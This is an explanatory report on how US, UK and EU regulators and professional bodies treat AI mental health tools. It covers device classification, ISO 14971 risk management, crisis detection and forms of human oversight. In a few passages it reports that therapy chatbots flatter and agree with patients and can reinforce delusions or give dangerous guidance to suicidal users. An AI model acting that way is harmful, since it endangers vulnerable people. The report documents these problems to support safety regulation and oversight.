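# Regulatory and professional guidance for AI in mental health care: risk management and human oversight

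## What are AI mental health tools, and what do risk management and human oversight mean?

AI mental health tools are software products that use artificial intelligence to help people in psychological distress or the clinicians who treat them. Some hold therapy-like conversations, while others sort patients by urgency, estimate the risk of suicide or write up a therapist's notes. Lawmakers, regulators and professional bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union mainly demand risk management and human oversight from the people who build and use these tools. Risk management is the documented cycle of finding what could go wrong, estimating and reducing the risk, judging the risk that remains, and revising all of this after release. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, check, override or stop the system.

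Risk management and human oversight can take different forms, depending largely on what the tool does. A therapist who corrects an AI-drafted note before filing it exercises human oversight, and so does a company employee who reads flagged chats a week after they took place. These two kinds of oversight give a patient in crisis very different protection.

### The main types of tool

Therapy chatbots talk directly to patients. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026) defines them as software that simulates conversation and may deliver psychological support, typically with no clinician involved in real time. Modern chatbots use generative AI, which composes new text, so nobody can list and check their answers in advance. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised no chatbot for mental health care, according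 to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

A prescription digital therapeutic is software that a clinician prescribes to treat a named disorder. In October 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a smartphone treatment for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as low motivation and social withdrawal. Patients use it in addition to clinician-managed outpatient care (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). These products do not have to contain AI. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which contained AI (FDA, 2025, *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*).

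Triage and prediction tools sort people but don't treat them. The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes several in *Digital Mental Health Technology*. One uses AI to choose which questions a patient answers, then gives the clinician a report on which conditions are likely. Another scores patient records and moves high-risk patients up the list for review. A third tracks how someone uses a phone and issues an alert when the pattern suggests a relapse.

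Note-writing software records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a summary. Some products could also give clinical advice. The MHRA gives the example of a product that adds suggested diagnoses and offers the clinician no way to review the reasoning behind them. A software update can add this kind of advice to a product that previously only wrote notes.

People also seek psychological advice from general-purpose assistants, which were not built for mental health care. The GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 told surveyors that they did so in 2025. In testimony to a US House committee, Wei (2025) treats AI companions, which are designed for social and emotional interaction, as a separate category.

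Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) makes the broadest distinction among AI mental health tools, between software that professionals use and chatbots that patients use on their own. The distinction matters because it affects who sees a mistake first. A psychiatrist may notice that a summary lists the wrong drug. Patients have less expertise to spot errors, so patient-facing functions may need stronger controls, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

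In August 2026 the FDA suggested a finer way to classify software, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). The agency would rate each software function on two scales: how far it acts by itself, from giving information to taking action, and how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. One app may contain several functions, each rated separately. Daniel Barron argues for the same approach in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, on the grounds that safety has meaning only relative to a defined job. He argues that a program that confuses time zones when booking appointments should not fall under the same rule as one that makes errors in a medication list.

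### Why mental health is a hard case for safety rules

Device regulation developed around machines that can burn, leak or misread, but a therapy chatbot can do harm with words alone, and each sentence may look harmless by itself. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means they agree with and flatter patients where a good therapist would challenge them, and the GAO notes that there is no universal switch to turn this off. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), two university researchers presented evidence at the committee's public meeting in November 2025 that large language models, the technology behind such chatbots, can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance to suicidal users.

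Measurement is also weak. No blood test shows whether depression has lifted, so clinicians and trial teams rely on what patients report. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire that the MHRA uses as a worked example, has nine questions scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 0 to 4 means no depression. Its last question asks about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Someone who answers "nearly every day" to that question and "not at all" to the other eight scores 3, which is in the "no depression" range. Software that acts only on the total would miss that answer. Improvement is hard to interpret too, because many patients improve on a placebo. Kuntz reports that patients in the Motivista trial improved by 6.8 points on the symptom scale with the real app and 4.2 with a dummy one.

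Crises are grave but rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in a thousand contains a real crisis, and that a program catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 conversations it would catch 95 crises, miss 5 and raise 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in fifty would be genuine, and Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA committee that staff often ignore frequent alerts. Rarity also makes serious harm hard to measure in trials. If 300 people use a chatbot and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

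Users may also grow attached to the system. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the same meeting about patients who formed one-sided relationships with AI tools that undercut the patients' own goal of socialising more. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, said in reply to a related question that some bond is part of therapy and that designers should direct it towards treatment rather than companionship. A rule against warmth would probably remove some of the benefit of therapy chatbots.

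### Hazard, harm, risk and residual risk

The vocabulary of risk management comes largely from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product that helps illustrate these terms, a chatbot that a clinician prescribes to adults with major depressive disorder who are not in therapy. The patient in the scenario uses it alone at home, has bouts of tearfulness, and has repeatedly refused to see a therapist.

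A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a chatbot failing to recognise a statement of suicidal intent. Harm is the injury itself, in this case a suicide attempt by a patient who was given a breathing exercise instead of a crisis line. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so the same hazard can carry a smaller risk among people with mild symptoms than among people who left a psychiatric ward last week.

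Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The maker might add a program that detects crisis language and a button that connects the patient to help with one tap, as the committee suggested. Some patients will still hint at suicide in words the program does not catch, and will not press the button.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the alternative. This patient has turned down human therapy and may get no therapy at all without the chatbot, which is a reason to tolerate some risk. But Diana Zuckerman, a health research advocate, told the FDA committee that people who avoid therapy are also likely to ignore warnings. If she is right, safeguards that rely on labels and reminders will work worst for the patients this product is meant to reach.

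### Three forms of human oversight, and escalation

Oversight can happen before an output takes effect, while the system runs, or afterwards. The depression chatbot could have any of the three.

Prior approval means that a clinician reads each reply before the patient sees it. This gives the tightest control but makes a chatbot much less useful, because a patient who writes at two in the morning would have to wait until office hours for a reply. Partial versions are more practical. The MHRA describes a peer-support forum where an algorithm screens every post, publishes the low-risk ones immediately and holds the others until a human coach has checked them. If the algorithm rates a dangerous post as low-risk, the coach never sees it.

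Under live monitoring, a person follows conversations as they happen and can step in. In the Therabot trial by Jacobson's team, staff read all messages in near real time, a classifier flagged signs of crisis and offered the user ways to get help, and team members carried out risk assessments when needed. The trial had good results on depression, anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms, but because the chatbot was monitored, a health service cannot infer from them how it would perform without monitoring.

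Later review means that someone checks records or samples after the event, so it helps future patients more than the current one. Woebot, an earlier mental health chatbot, worked this way. Alison Darcy, whose company built it, writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume that Woebot told users that no human was reading along. When it detected worrying language, it pointed them to human services, and staff reviewed those transcripts afterwards. A safety committee chaired by an outside physician met regularly. Darcy reports that the product reached more than 1.5 million people and that the company detected no serious adverse events. However, the company learned of events from user reports, surveys and flagged transcripts, so it might have missed a person who came to harm and stopped typing.

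Escalation means handing a user over to a person or a crisis service when danger signs appear. It differs from oversight, though documents often combine the two. Software can escalate a case automatically, as Woebot did, without any employee knowing about it. For the depression chatbot, the FDA committee wanted the patient and clinician to agree on a plan for worsening symptoms before first use, so that whoever receives the handover expects it.

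The common phrase "human in the loop" obscures these distinctions. At the FDA meeting, the chief executive of one app company used it to mean a licensed counsellor who intervenes when a chat suggests abuse or danger. Another speaker distinguished clinicians "in" the loop from clinicians "on" it. The committee concluded that the field needs a shared scale of autonomy and impact, and discussed using the levels that engineers apply to self-driving cars as a model. A committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop rule with too few people. The executive suggested requiring enough licensed staff for the number of users and holding those staff accountable.

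### Which texts bind, and whom

Documents on AI in mental health differ greatly in legal force. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, whose definition of a device sets the limits of the FDA's authority over software. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) reports that state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law. Mathematica's *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* notes that Utah already requires mental health chatbots to make clear disclosures and protect privacy.

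In the United States and the United Kingdom, a regulation is a detailed, legally binding rule that an agency or minister makes under a statute. In the EU, a regulation, such as the Medical Device Regulation or the AI Act, is itself top-level legislation and applies directly in every member state.

Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law. A company may depart from it if it can satisfy the law another way, but few do so without good reason, because reviewers will probably follow the guidance when they assess an application. A regulator can also use guidance to announce that it won't enforce a rule in certain cases, which is called enforcement discretion. For example, the FDA does not enforce device requirements against an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".

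Some official papers have even less force. The FDA issued its two-scale proposal in a discussion paper and took comments until 19 October 2026. That paper is neither draft guidance nor policy and sets no current expectations, as the law firm Katten stresses in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. The agency's 2025 briefing on generative AI in mental health carries a similar disclaimer. Companies read such papers closely for hints, but the papers impose no requirements.

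Technical standards such as ISO 14971 are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. In practice, device makers follow them because this is the accepted way to show that they have met a legal duty. Professional codes bind only members of the profession, so a psychologist who breaks one may face discipline, but a company that sells a chatbot directly to consumers has no professional licence that could be revoked.

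The main bodies are these:

- The FDA decides which medical devices, including software, companies may sell in the United States.
- The MHRA regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom.
- NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, reviews clinical and economic evidence and advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use.
- The European Parliament and the Council pass EU device and AI law, and the European Commission issues guidance on it.
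- US states license clinicians and increasingly write their own chatbot laws.
- Professional associations, among them the American Psychological Association and the American Psychiatric Association, write codes and advice for their members.

### The product lifecycle

Duties apply at particular points in a product's life, which the FDA defines as running from first conception to final decommissioning and disposal. The MHRA stresses that makers repeat the steps in this cycle. Most duties fall within six stages.

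During design, the maker of the depression chatbot lists its hazards and defines its intended purpose ("intended use" in US law), meaning what it is for and for whom. Testing covers the software first, then whether patients can use it safely, and then, in a trial, whether it helps them. At release, the product needs a label and instructions, and the regulator becomes involved if it counts as a medical device. During use, the prescriber and the health service share responsibility with the maker, who collects complaints and reports of harm.

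Updates are the hardest thing for the scheme to handle. Many chatbots run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company built and may change on its own schedule. The depression chatbot could therefore behave differently from how it did in its trial, even if its maker hasn't changed any code. The MHRA expects makers to review every product change, update the risk assessment and the information for users, and check whether the product's legal status has changed.

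Withdrawal of a tool from use gets the least attention, though a patient may be halfway through treatment and attached to the chatbot when the company shuts it down. Someone has to tell the prescriber beforehand and arrange other care.

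## When does a mental health tool count as a medical device?

Most duties in the product lifecycle apply only to medical devices, and whether a tool counts as one depends mainly on what its maker claims it is for. Two companies could sell the same chatbot, one to help people unwind after work and the other to treat depression. Device law would cover only the depression product, even though both might well have the same users.

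The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union all start from a product's intended purpose. They differ on which claims make it a medical device and how strictly they regulate such devices.

### The British test: purpose, function and class

The MHRA's guidance on digital mental health technology (version 1.3, July 2026) sets out the decision in a fixed order. The maker first writes down the software's intended purpose and lists its functions. If the purpose is medical and the functions are complex enough, the product qualifies as medical device software. The maker then works out its risk class, which determines whether an outside body must assess the product before sale.

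The MHRA judges a product's purpose from its label, instructions, technical documents, website, advertisements and social media posts, so a maker can't settle the purpose through the label alone. The MHRA also suggests checking what typical users think the product is for and how they use it.

Software has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task directed at a clinical condition. The MHRA's examples of clinical tasks include triage, tracking symptoms, teaching coping skills and acting as an "AI therapist". The condition must be at a level that a clinician could diagnose or would consider clinically relevant. An app that tracks anxiety levels therefore has a medical purpose, but one that tracks an athlete's mental performance does not.

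Small changes in wording can change whether a product has a medical purpose. In one of the MHRA's examples, a product that "supports treatment of poor sleep" has no medical purpose, despite the word "treatment", because it is only for well-being and sub-clinical problems. The purpose becomes medical if the maker adds that the poor sleep may be part of insomnia disorder or major depressive disorder, or claims that better sleep can prevent depression. Reducing stress is a well-being aim for the general public, but it becomes a medical one when the maker offers the product to people with epilepsy, because they have a diagnosed condition.

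The MHRA will also infer a medical purpose that the maker has not stated. For example, if a well-being app includes the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and lets people keep using the app whatever they score, it evidently serves people in the "severe depression" range, such as someone who scores 22. Use or recommendation by an NHS service also suggests a medical purpose.

Software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device only if it also has high functionality. The MHRA treats a function as low functionality if it only stores information, passes it on unchanged, shows fixed content or performs a calculation that users can easily check. Functions that respond interactively, personalise their output or run calculations that users can't easily check have high functionality. A set of ten fixed teaching modules with worksheets has low functionality, so it falls outside device law even if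 its purpose is medical. An added exercise in which the user writes a distressing thought on an on-screen leaf and watches it float down a river would have high functionality.

The MHRA counts any use of AI as high functionality. In its example, a fixed sign-in form that collects a name and date of birth has low functionality, while a generative AI chatbot that collects similar details in conversation has high functionality. A chatbot that only books appointments still isn't a device, because it has no medical purpose. But if the purpose is medical, the maker of an AI tool can't argue that the software is too simple to regulate.

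British guidance has a narrow exemption for easily checked calculations. An app that adds up PHQ-9 answers can qualify, but the maker needs user studies showing that typical users can spot a wrong score without a calculator. Makers who seek EU certification cannot use this exemption.

The British system looks most dated in its risk classes. Great Britain still applies classification rules from a 1993 EU directive. Rule 9 covers therapeutic devices that deliver energy to the body, and Rule 10 covers diagnosis. Everything else falls into class I under Rule 12. A chatbot that only treats depression delivers no energy and makes no diagnosis, so under these rules it belongs in class I, although the MHRA gives no such example. In the press release *Digital mental health technologies guidance launched to help manufacturers and safeguard users*, the MHRA describes class I devices as low-risk and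 says that manufacturers certify these themselves, while devices in class IIa and above need assessment by an independent body.

Diagnostic tools face stricter rules. The MHRA's example is a tool that collects information about patients and reports the probability of various mental health conditions. Clinicians rely on its output to choose a treatment pathway and spend less time with patients as a result. Because this output is decisive information, the tool belongs in class IIa. A manufacturer who disagrees must have evidence before launch that clinicians do not rely on the tool in this way, and must keep checking after launch. The MHRA suggests building the check into the product, for instance by requiring clinicians to record what else they considered and flagging cases where they overrode the software.

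The EU's newer and stricter device regulation applies in Northern Ireland. Many app stores treat the United Kingdom as a single market, so a maker who sells through them has to meet both EU and British rules. Great Britain's light rules for treatment chatbots may therefore help only makers who reach patients without using those stores. The government is still drafting new classification rules for software. The second phase of the MHRA's mental health technology project began in May 2026 and runs until autumn 2028.

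### The FDA's three tiers

The FDA sorts mental health software into three tiers of rising risk. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), presented at the agency's advisory committee meeting in November 2025, gives an example of each. An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device. A coping "Skill of the Day" app for people with diagnosed anxiety falls under enforcement discretion. The agency focuses its oversight on the highest tier, which includes computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders that patients use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment.

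Neither the motivational app nor the coping-skills app needs FDA review, but the motivational app has stronger legal protection. In 2016 Congress removed software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle from the legal definition of a device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA can't reverse that by itself, but it could end its leniency towards the coping-skills app by revising its guidance.

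The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance dated 6 January that replaced a 2019 version, sets out the boundary for wellness products. A general wellness product must be low-risk, and its maker may claim only that it supports general health or a healthy lifestyle. The maker may say that it promotes relaxation, manages stress or boosts self-esteem, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. The maker may still mention anxiety by linking it to a healthy habit in the approved wording. The FDA's example is an app that records sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety".

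The FDA also lists features that disqualify a product if they appear in its labelling, advertising, user interface or functions:

- mention of particular diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds;
- alerts or prompts that recommend a specific clinical action;
- treatment guidance meant to shape medical care;
- claims that the product is clinically accurate, is "medical grade" or can replace an authorised device;
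- a stated purpose of diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease.

The ban on naming diseases is hard to reconcile with the permitted claim about anxiety. The list follows a passage on sensors, so the FDA may have meant it mainly for them, but the wording covers products in general. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) found that the revision introduces new questions and a few ambiguities that makers may struggle with in practice.

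The main change concerns sensors. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that the policy now expressly includes wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate variability. A stress app could show the user a trend in heart rate variability from a watch and remain a wellness product. When a reading falls outside the usual range, the app could also suggest that seeing a professional may help, but that message could not name a disorder or call the reading abnormal.

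These limits may discourage useful safety features. A maker who adds a crisis detector to a stress-relief chatbot might worry that telling a suicidal user to seek emergency care counts as a prompt for specific clinical action. The FDA does not address that case. A sensible regulator would be unlikely to penalise such a message, but a cautious lawyer could still advise vaguer wording.

The low-risk requirement is also hard to apply to therapy-like conversation. A product fails it if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or involves a technology that could endanger people unless specific controls apply. The FDA's examples include lasers, sunlamps and electrical stimulation of the brain, none of which involves harm from words. A chatbot that reinforces delusions could arguably count as a dangerous technology. The FDA also advises makers to consider whether it already regulates products of the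 same type, as it does computerised therapy. A stress-relief claim alone may therefore not be enough to avoid regulation, even though it is on the list of permitted claims.

### Software that advises clinicians

American law has a separate exemption for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps professionals decide on care. The FDA explains it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. The software has to meet four criteria:

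1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses and published guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

Therapy chatbots can't use this exemption, because decision support software for patients or carers counts as a device. The FDA may still choose not to regulate some patient-facing software because of its other policies, including the wellness policy.

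In two of the FDA's examples, whether a program counts as a device depends on whether the doctor can review its reasoning. One program ranks approved cancer drugs for a patient by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. It is not a device, because the doctor can read the full studies, see which ones best match the patient and check the drugs' warnings. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but provides neither the full studies nor the closest matches, so it is a device. It would probably no longer be one if its maker added that information, even if the ranking stayed the same.

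Software meant for urgent decisions is also less likely to qualify for the exemption. The FDA believes that clinicians who must act quickly lack time to review the software's reasoning and are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that the January text did not relax this position, since several of the new examples still treat time-critical software as a device. Some readers had thought it did because the FDA removed time-critical decisions from its explanation of the third criterion.

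The January revision relaxed the policy on software that offers a single recommendation, which used to be harder to exempt than software that offers several options. The FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a program that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program is a device if it predicts an event within 24 hours. The FDA gives no suicide example, but by analogy, a tool that estimates suicide risk over the coming year might qualify for enforcement discretion, while one that warns a clinician that a patient is in danger tonight would almost certainly be a device.

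When he introduced the changes as FDA commissioner, Marty Makary said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington, however, judges in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA kept many of its existing policies and did not fundamentally move towards deregulation. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the agency issued both documents without seeking public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

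In Britain, the MHRA counts AI software with a medical purpose as a device even when only professionals use it. In the United States, the same software may be exempt from regulation if it shows its reasoning clearly enough.

### Rule 11 and the EU AI Act

Whether software counts as a device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation also depends on its intended purpose, but the EU definition expressly includes prediction and prognosis. Rule 11 is the main rule for classifying software. It places software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa. If those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, the software is in class IIb, and if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration, it is in class III. Software for monitoring physiological processes is in class IIa or IIb. All other software is in class I.

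EU regulators interpret the regulation in the guidance document MDCG 2019-11 Rev 1. The MHRA explains that device law covers software only if it does more than store, transmit or search data. If several classification rules fit a product, the strictest applies. The MHRA concludes that almost all mental health software that qualifies as a device will be at least class IIa under EU law.

That conclusion depends on a broad reading of Rule 11. The MHRA considers the rule's wording "generally applicable" to mental health devices, and a therapy chatbot constantly selects what to say or suggest next based on what the patient has written. A manufacturer could still argue that the chatbot delivers treatment and does not inform anyone's decisions, which would leave it in class I. But even class IIa may be too low. A bad decision about someone with severe depression can lead to suicide, which points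 to class III on a literal reading of Rule 11.

Device class also largely decides whether the AI Act treats a tool as high-risk. AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or another product regulated under product safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs assessment by an independent body before sale. Since class IIa devices need this assessment and ordinary class I software does not, Rule 11 places nearly all AI mental health devices in the high-risk group. High-risk status brings duties on risk management and human oversight, among others. Stand-alone systems can also qualify as high-risk if they are listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services.

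These high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published on 24 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review confirms that the later date covers medical devices. Most of the rest of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that sells an AI treatment for depression in the EU today must therefore comply fully with device law, but the AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to it for another twenty months.

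The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others. Without the rest, makers lack an agreed way to show that they comply.

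Legislators also disagreed about which products the high-risk rules should cover. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a dispute over Annex I, the list of product safety laws, held up the deal in April 2026. In December 2025, the European Commission had proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation to move medical devices to another part of that list, where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The August 2028 date still stands, but it may have little effect on therapy chatbots if the Parliament and the Council accept that proposal.

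Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus changes are largely cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Someone worried about patient safety could object to the postponement for the opposite reason, because device law alone will have to deal with generative AI for longer.

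### One chatbot under three claims

The following examples use the same generative AI chatbot, which talks with adults on their phones and suggests exercises. Only the maker's claim about it changes.

| Claim | Great Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helps you relax and manage everyday stress" | Not a device | General wellness product, if low-risk | Not a device |
| "Treats depression" | Device, class I, which the maker certifies | Device under full FDA oversight | Device, class IIa or higher; high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028 |
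| "Diagnoses depression" | Device, class IIa, with independent assessment | Device under full FDA oversight | Device, class IIa or higher; high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028 |

In British terms, the chatbot with the stress-relief claim has high functionality but no medical purpose. However, if the maker adds a PHQ-9 and lets people with high scores continue, the MHRA could infer that the product is for people with depression. In the United States, mentioning depression in an advertisement might be enough for the chatbot to lose its wellness status.

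A tool that claims to treat depression can rely on its British class I status alone only if its maker keeps it out of Northern Ireland and any app store that serves it. Otherwise EU law also applies, and the maker needs an independent assessment. In the United States, the category for computerised behavioural therapy covers software that supplements treatment supervised by a clinician. A chatbot for people to use alone doesn't fit that category, so its maker probably couldn't use the same regulatory route as earlier products.

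A chatbot that claims to diagnose goes into a higher device class in Britain, even if it never uses the word "diagnosis". The MHRA considers that an indicative diagnosis may be enough when the tool is for members of the public. In the EU, Rule 22 puts a therapeutic device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it manages the patient. The rule gives automatic defibrillators and closed-loop systems as examples. It is at least an open question whether the rule would cover a chatbot that identified depression and then chose the course of treatment itself.

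The British outcome is the hardest to defend on safety grounds. A maker can self-certify and sell a chatbot that treats someone with severe depression for months, but it needs an outside assessor for one that only tells the person they may be depressed. This is because the rules judge the danger of a treatment by the energy it delivers, which made more sense for electrical equipment.

### Should the maker's claim decide?

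A test based on intended purpose is relatively clear and easy to enforce. A maker decides what to claim before its product goes on sale, so it can find out which rules apply in time to plan a trial. A regulator can prove a breach with a screenshot of an advertisement. The test also requires a company that claims its product treats depression to show that it does. Finally, it keeps ordinary tools such as diaries and search engines out of device law. People confide in these too, so a rule based only on what users do could turn their makers into device manufacturers without their knowledge.

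Critics of this test object that makers can keep a product from counting as a medical device through careful wording. In *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026), the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises companies to keep their claims, interfaces and marketing strictly focused on wellness. This is sound legal advice, but a company can follow it without making its chatbot any safer.

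The MHRA partly answers this question with an example. A product's website mentions only well-being, but the maker's social media posts suggest that it reduces the risk of depression, or family doctors regularly recommend it to patients with moderate depression. The maker can either treat the product as a medical device or remove the medical references and make sure that professionals are not recommending it and that nobody is using it for a medical purpose.

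This deals with disclaimers that the rest of the marketing contradicts, but it is less effective against a maker who stays quiet. A maker can delete a few posts in minutes, and patients who have already found the app may keep using it. It is also unclear how a small company would stop family doctors from recommending its product.

Money probably does more than wording to bring makers into the regulatory system. Guerrieri notes that Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, changed its payment rules in 2025 to cover computerised behavioural therapy devices that the FDA has authorised. To get this income, a company has to make a medical claim and support it. Companies that rely on subscriptions lack this incentive, even if many of their customers use their wellness apps as therapy.

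## How does risk management work, step by step?

Once a mental health tool counts as a medical device, its maker must document how it manages the product's risks. Most makers follow ISO 14971 to do this. EU device law requires a continuous risk management process without prescribing a method, according to *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*, and the MHRA and the FDA both accept ISO 14971 as the main guide.

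The International Organization for Standardization published the standard's current edition, ISO (2019), in December 2019 and confirmed it in March 2025.

This section uses the example of a generative AI chatbot that treats adults with mild to moderate depression. The hazard is that it misses a statement of suicidal intent. The FDA's advisers flagged this hazard, according to National Law Review. All figures for this chatbot are illustrative.

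### Planning and finding hazards

The maker first writes a plan that sets out who will do the work and how much risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level, so each maker writes its own criteria, although a regulator or outside assessor can challenge them. The maker should write these criteria before any testing, because otherwise it could set them to match whatever its software achieved. The maker keeps the documents from every step in a risk management file, as MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains.

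Next, the maker describes the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. For this chatbot, the obvious misuse is by people who are more ill than the intended patients. *Considerations for regulation and evaluation of digital mental health technologies* (2024), by Hopkin, Branson and colleagues at the MHRA and NICE, warns of a substantial risk of harm if someone in crisis uses a tool meant for mild to moderate symptoms and the tool can't recognise the crisis and direct them to help. Makers can't identify misuse until they have decided who the intended patients are, but the paper finds that many describe their product's purpose too vaguely.

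Engineers have several methods for finding hazards, some of which grew out of aviation and nuclear safety, according to *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* from BSI, the British standards body. In fault tree analysis, they start from a harm and work back through its possible causes. If a suicidal patient gets no help, the patient may never have mentioned the intent, the software may not have recognised the wording, or nobody may have acted on its alert. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers take each component and work out how it could fail. A crisis detector might fail on slang, spelling mistakes, or a hint such as "I won't be needing my tickets next month".

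### Estimating and evaluating the risk

The maker next estimates how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. Makers often calculate the probability by multiplying the chance that a dangerous situation arises by the chance that it then leads to harm. Suppose that 2% of conversations include a statement of suicidal intent, that the chatbot cannot detect these statements, and that one in a hundred of them leads to a suicide attempt that a good response would have prevented. The probability of harm is then 2% of 1%, or one in 5,000 conversations. For a service with a million conversations a month, that amounts to 200 such attempts a month.

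The one-in-a-hundred figure is the weakest part of this estimate. To measure it, the maker would have to know what would have happened if the chatbot had responded well.

The severity of lesser harms is harder to grade than that of a death. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, 20 experts on digital mental health in the UK took part in three rounds of an online survey and reached consensus on 41 of 64 items. They recommended redefining serious adverse events for digital mental health products and reassessing short-term worsening of symptoms as a risk. For example, a patient who starts to confront a painful memory may feel worse for a week because the therapy is working.

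The maker then compares the estimate with the criteria in its plan, often using a risk matrix, a grid of severity against probability. One preventable suicide attempt per 5,000 conversations would fail any sensible criteria, so the maker has to reduce the risk.

### Controlling the risk

To control risks under ISO 14971, the maker first tries to make the design itself safe, then adds protective measures, and only then relies on warnings and training.

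A safer design might screen for suicidal thoughts before treatment starts and send anyone at high risk to a clinician. Whenever self-harm comes up, it might also replace generated text with fixed replies written by clinicians. Protective measures include a crisis detector, a one-tap link to a helpline and staff who review alerts. A notice that the chatbot is not for emergencies comes last, because patients may ignore it.

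Suppose the maker adds a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of conversations with suicidal intent that it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it doesn't flag. If 200 of 10,000 conversations contain suicidal intent, the detector flags 180 of them and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, producing 490 false alarms. Only 180 of the 670 alerts, or 27%, are genuine.

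At ten minutes per alert, review takes about 112 hours. The maker needs three full-time reviewers if the 10,000 conversations arrive over a week, or 14 people on eight-hour shifts if they arrive in a day.

The maker can change this workload by moving the threshold, which is the score at which the detector raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Three possible settings for the same 10,000 conversations might look like this:

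| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Genuine alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 75% | 99% | 150 | 50 | 98 | 60% | 41 hours |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 95% | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% | 112 hours |
| Low threshold | 97% | 85% | 194 | 6 | 1,470 | 12% | 277 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 30 more people and adds a little over two hours of review for each additional person caught. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches only 14 more and adds almost 12 hours for each.

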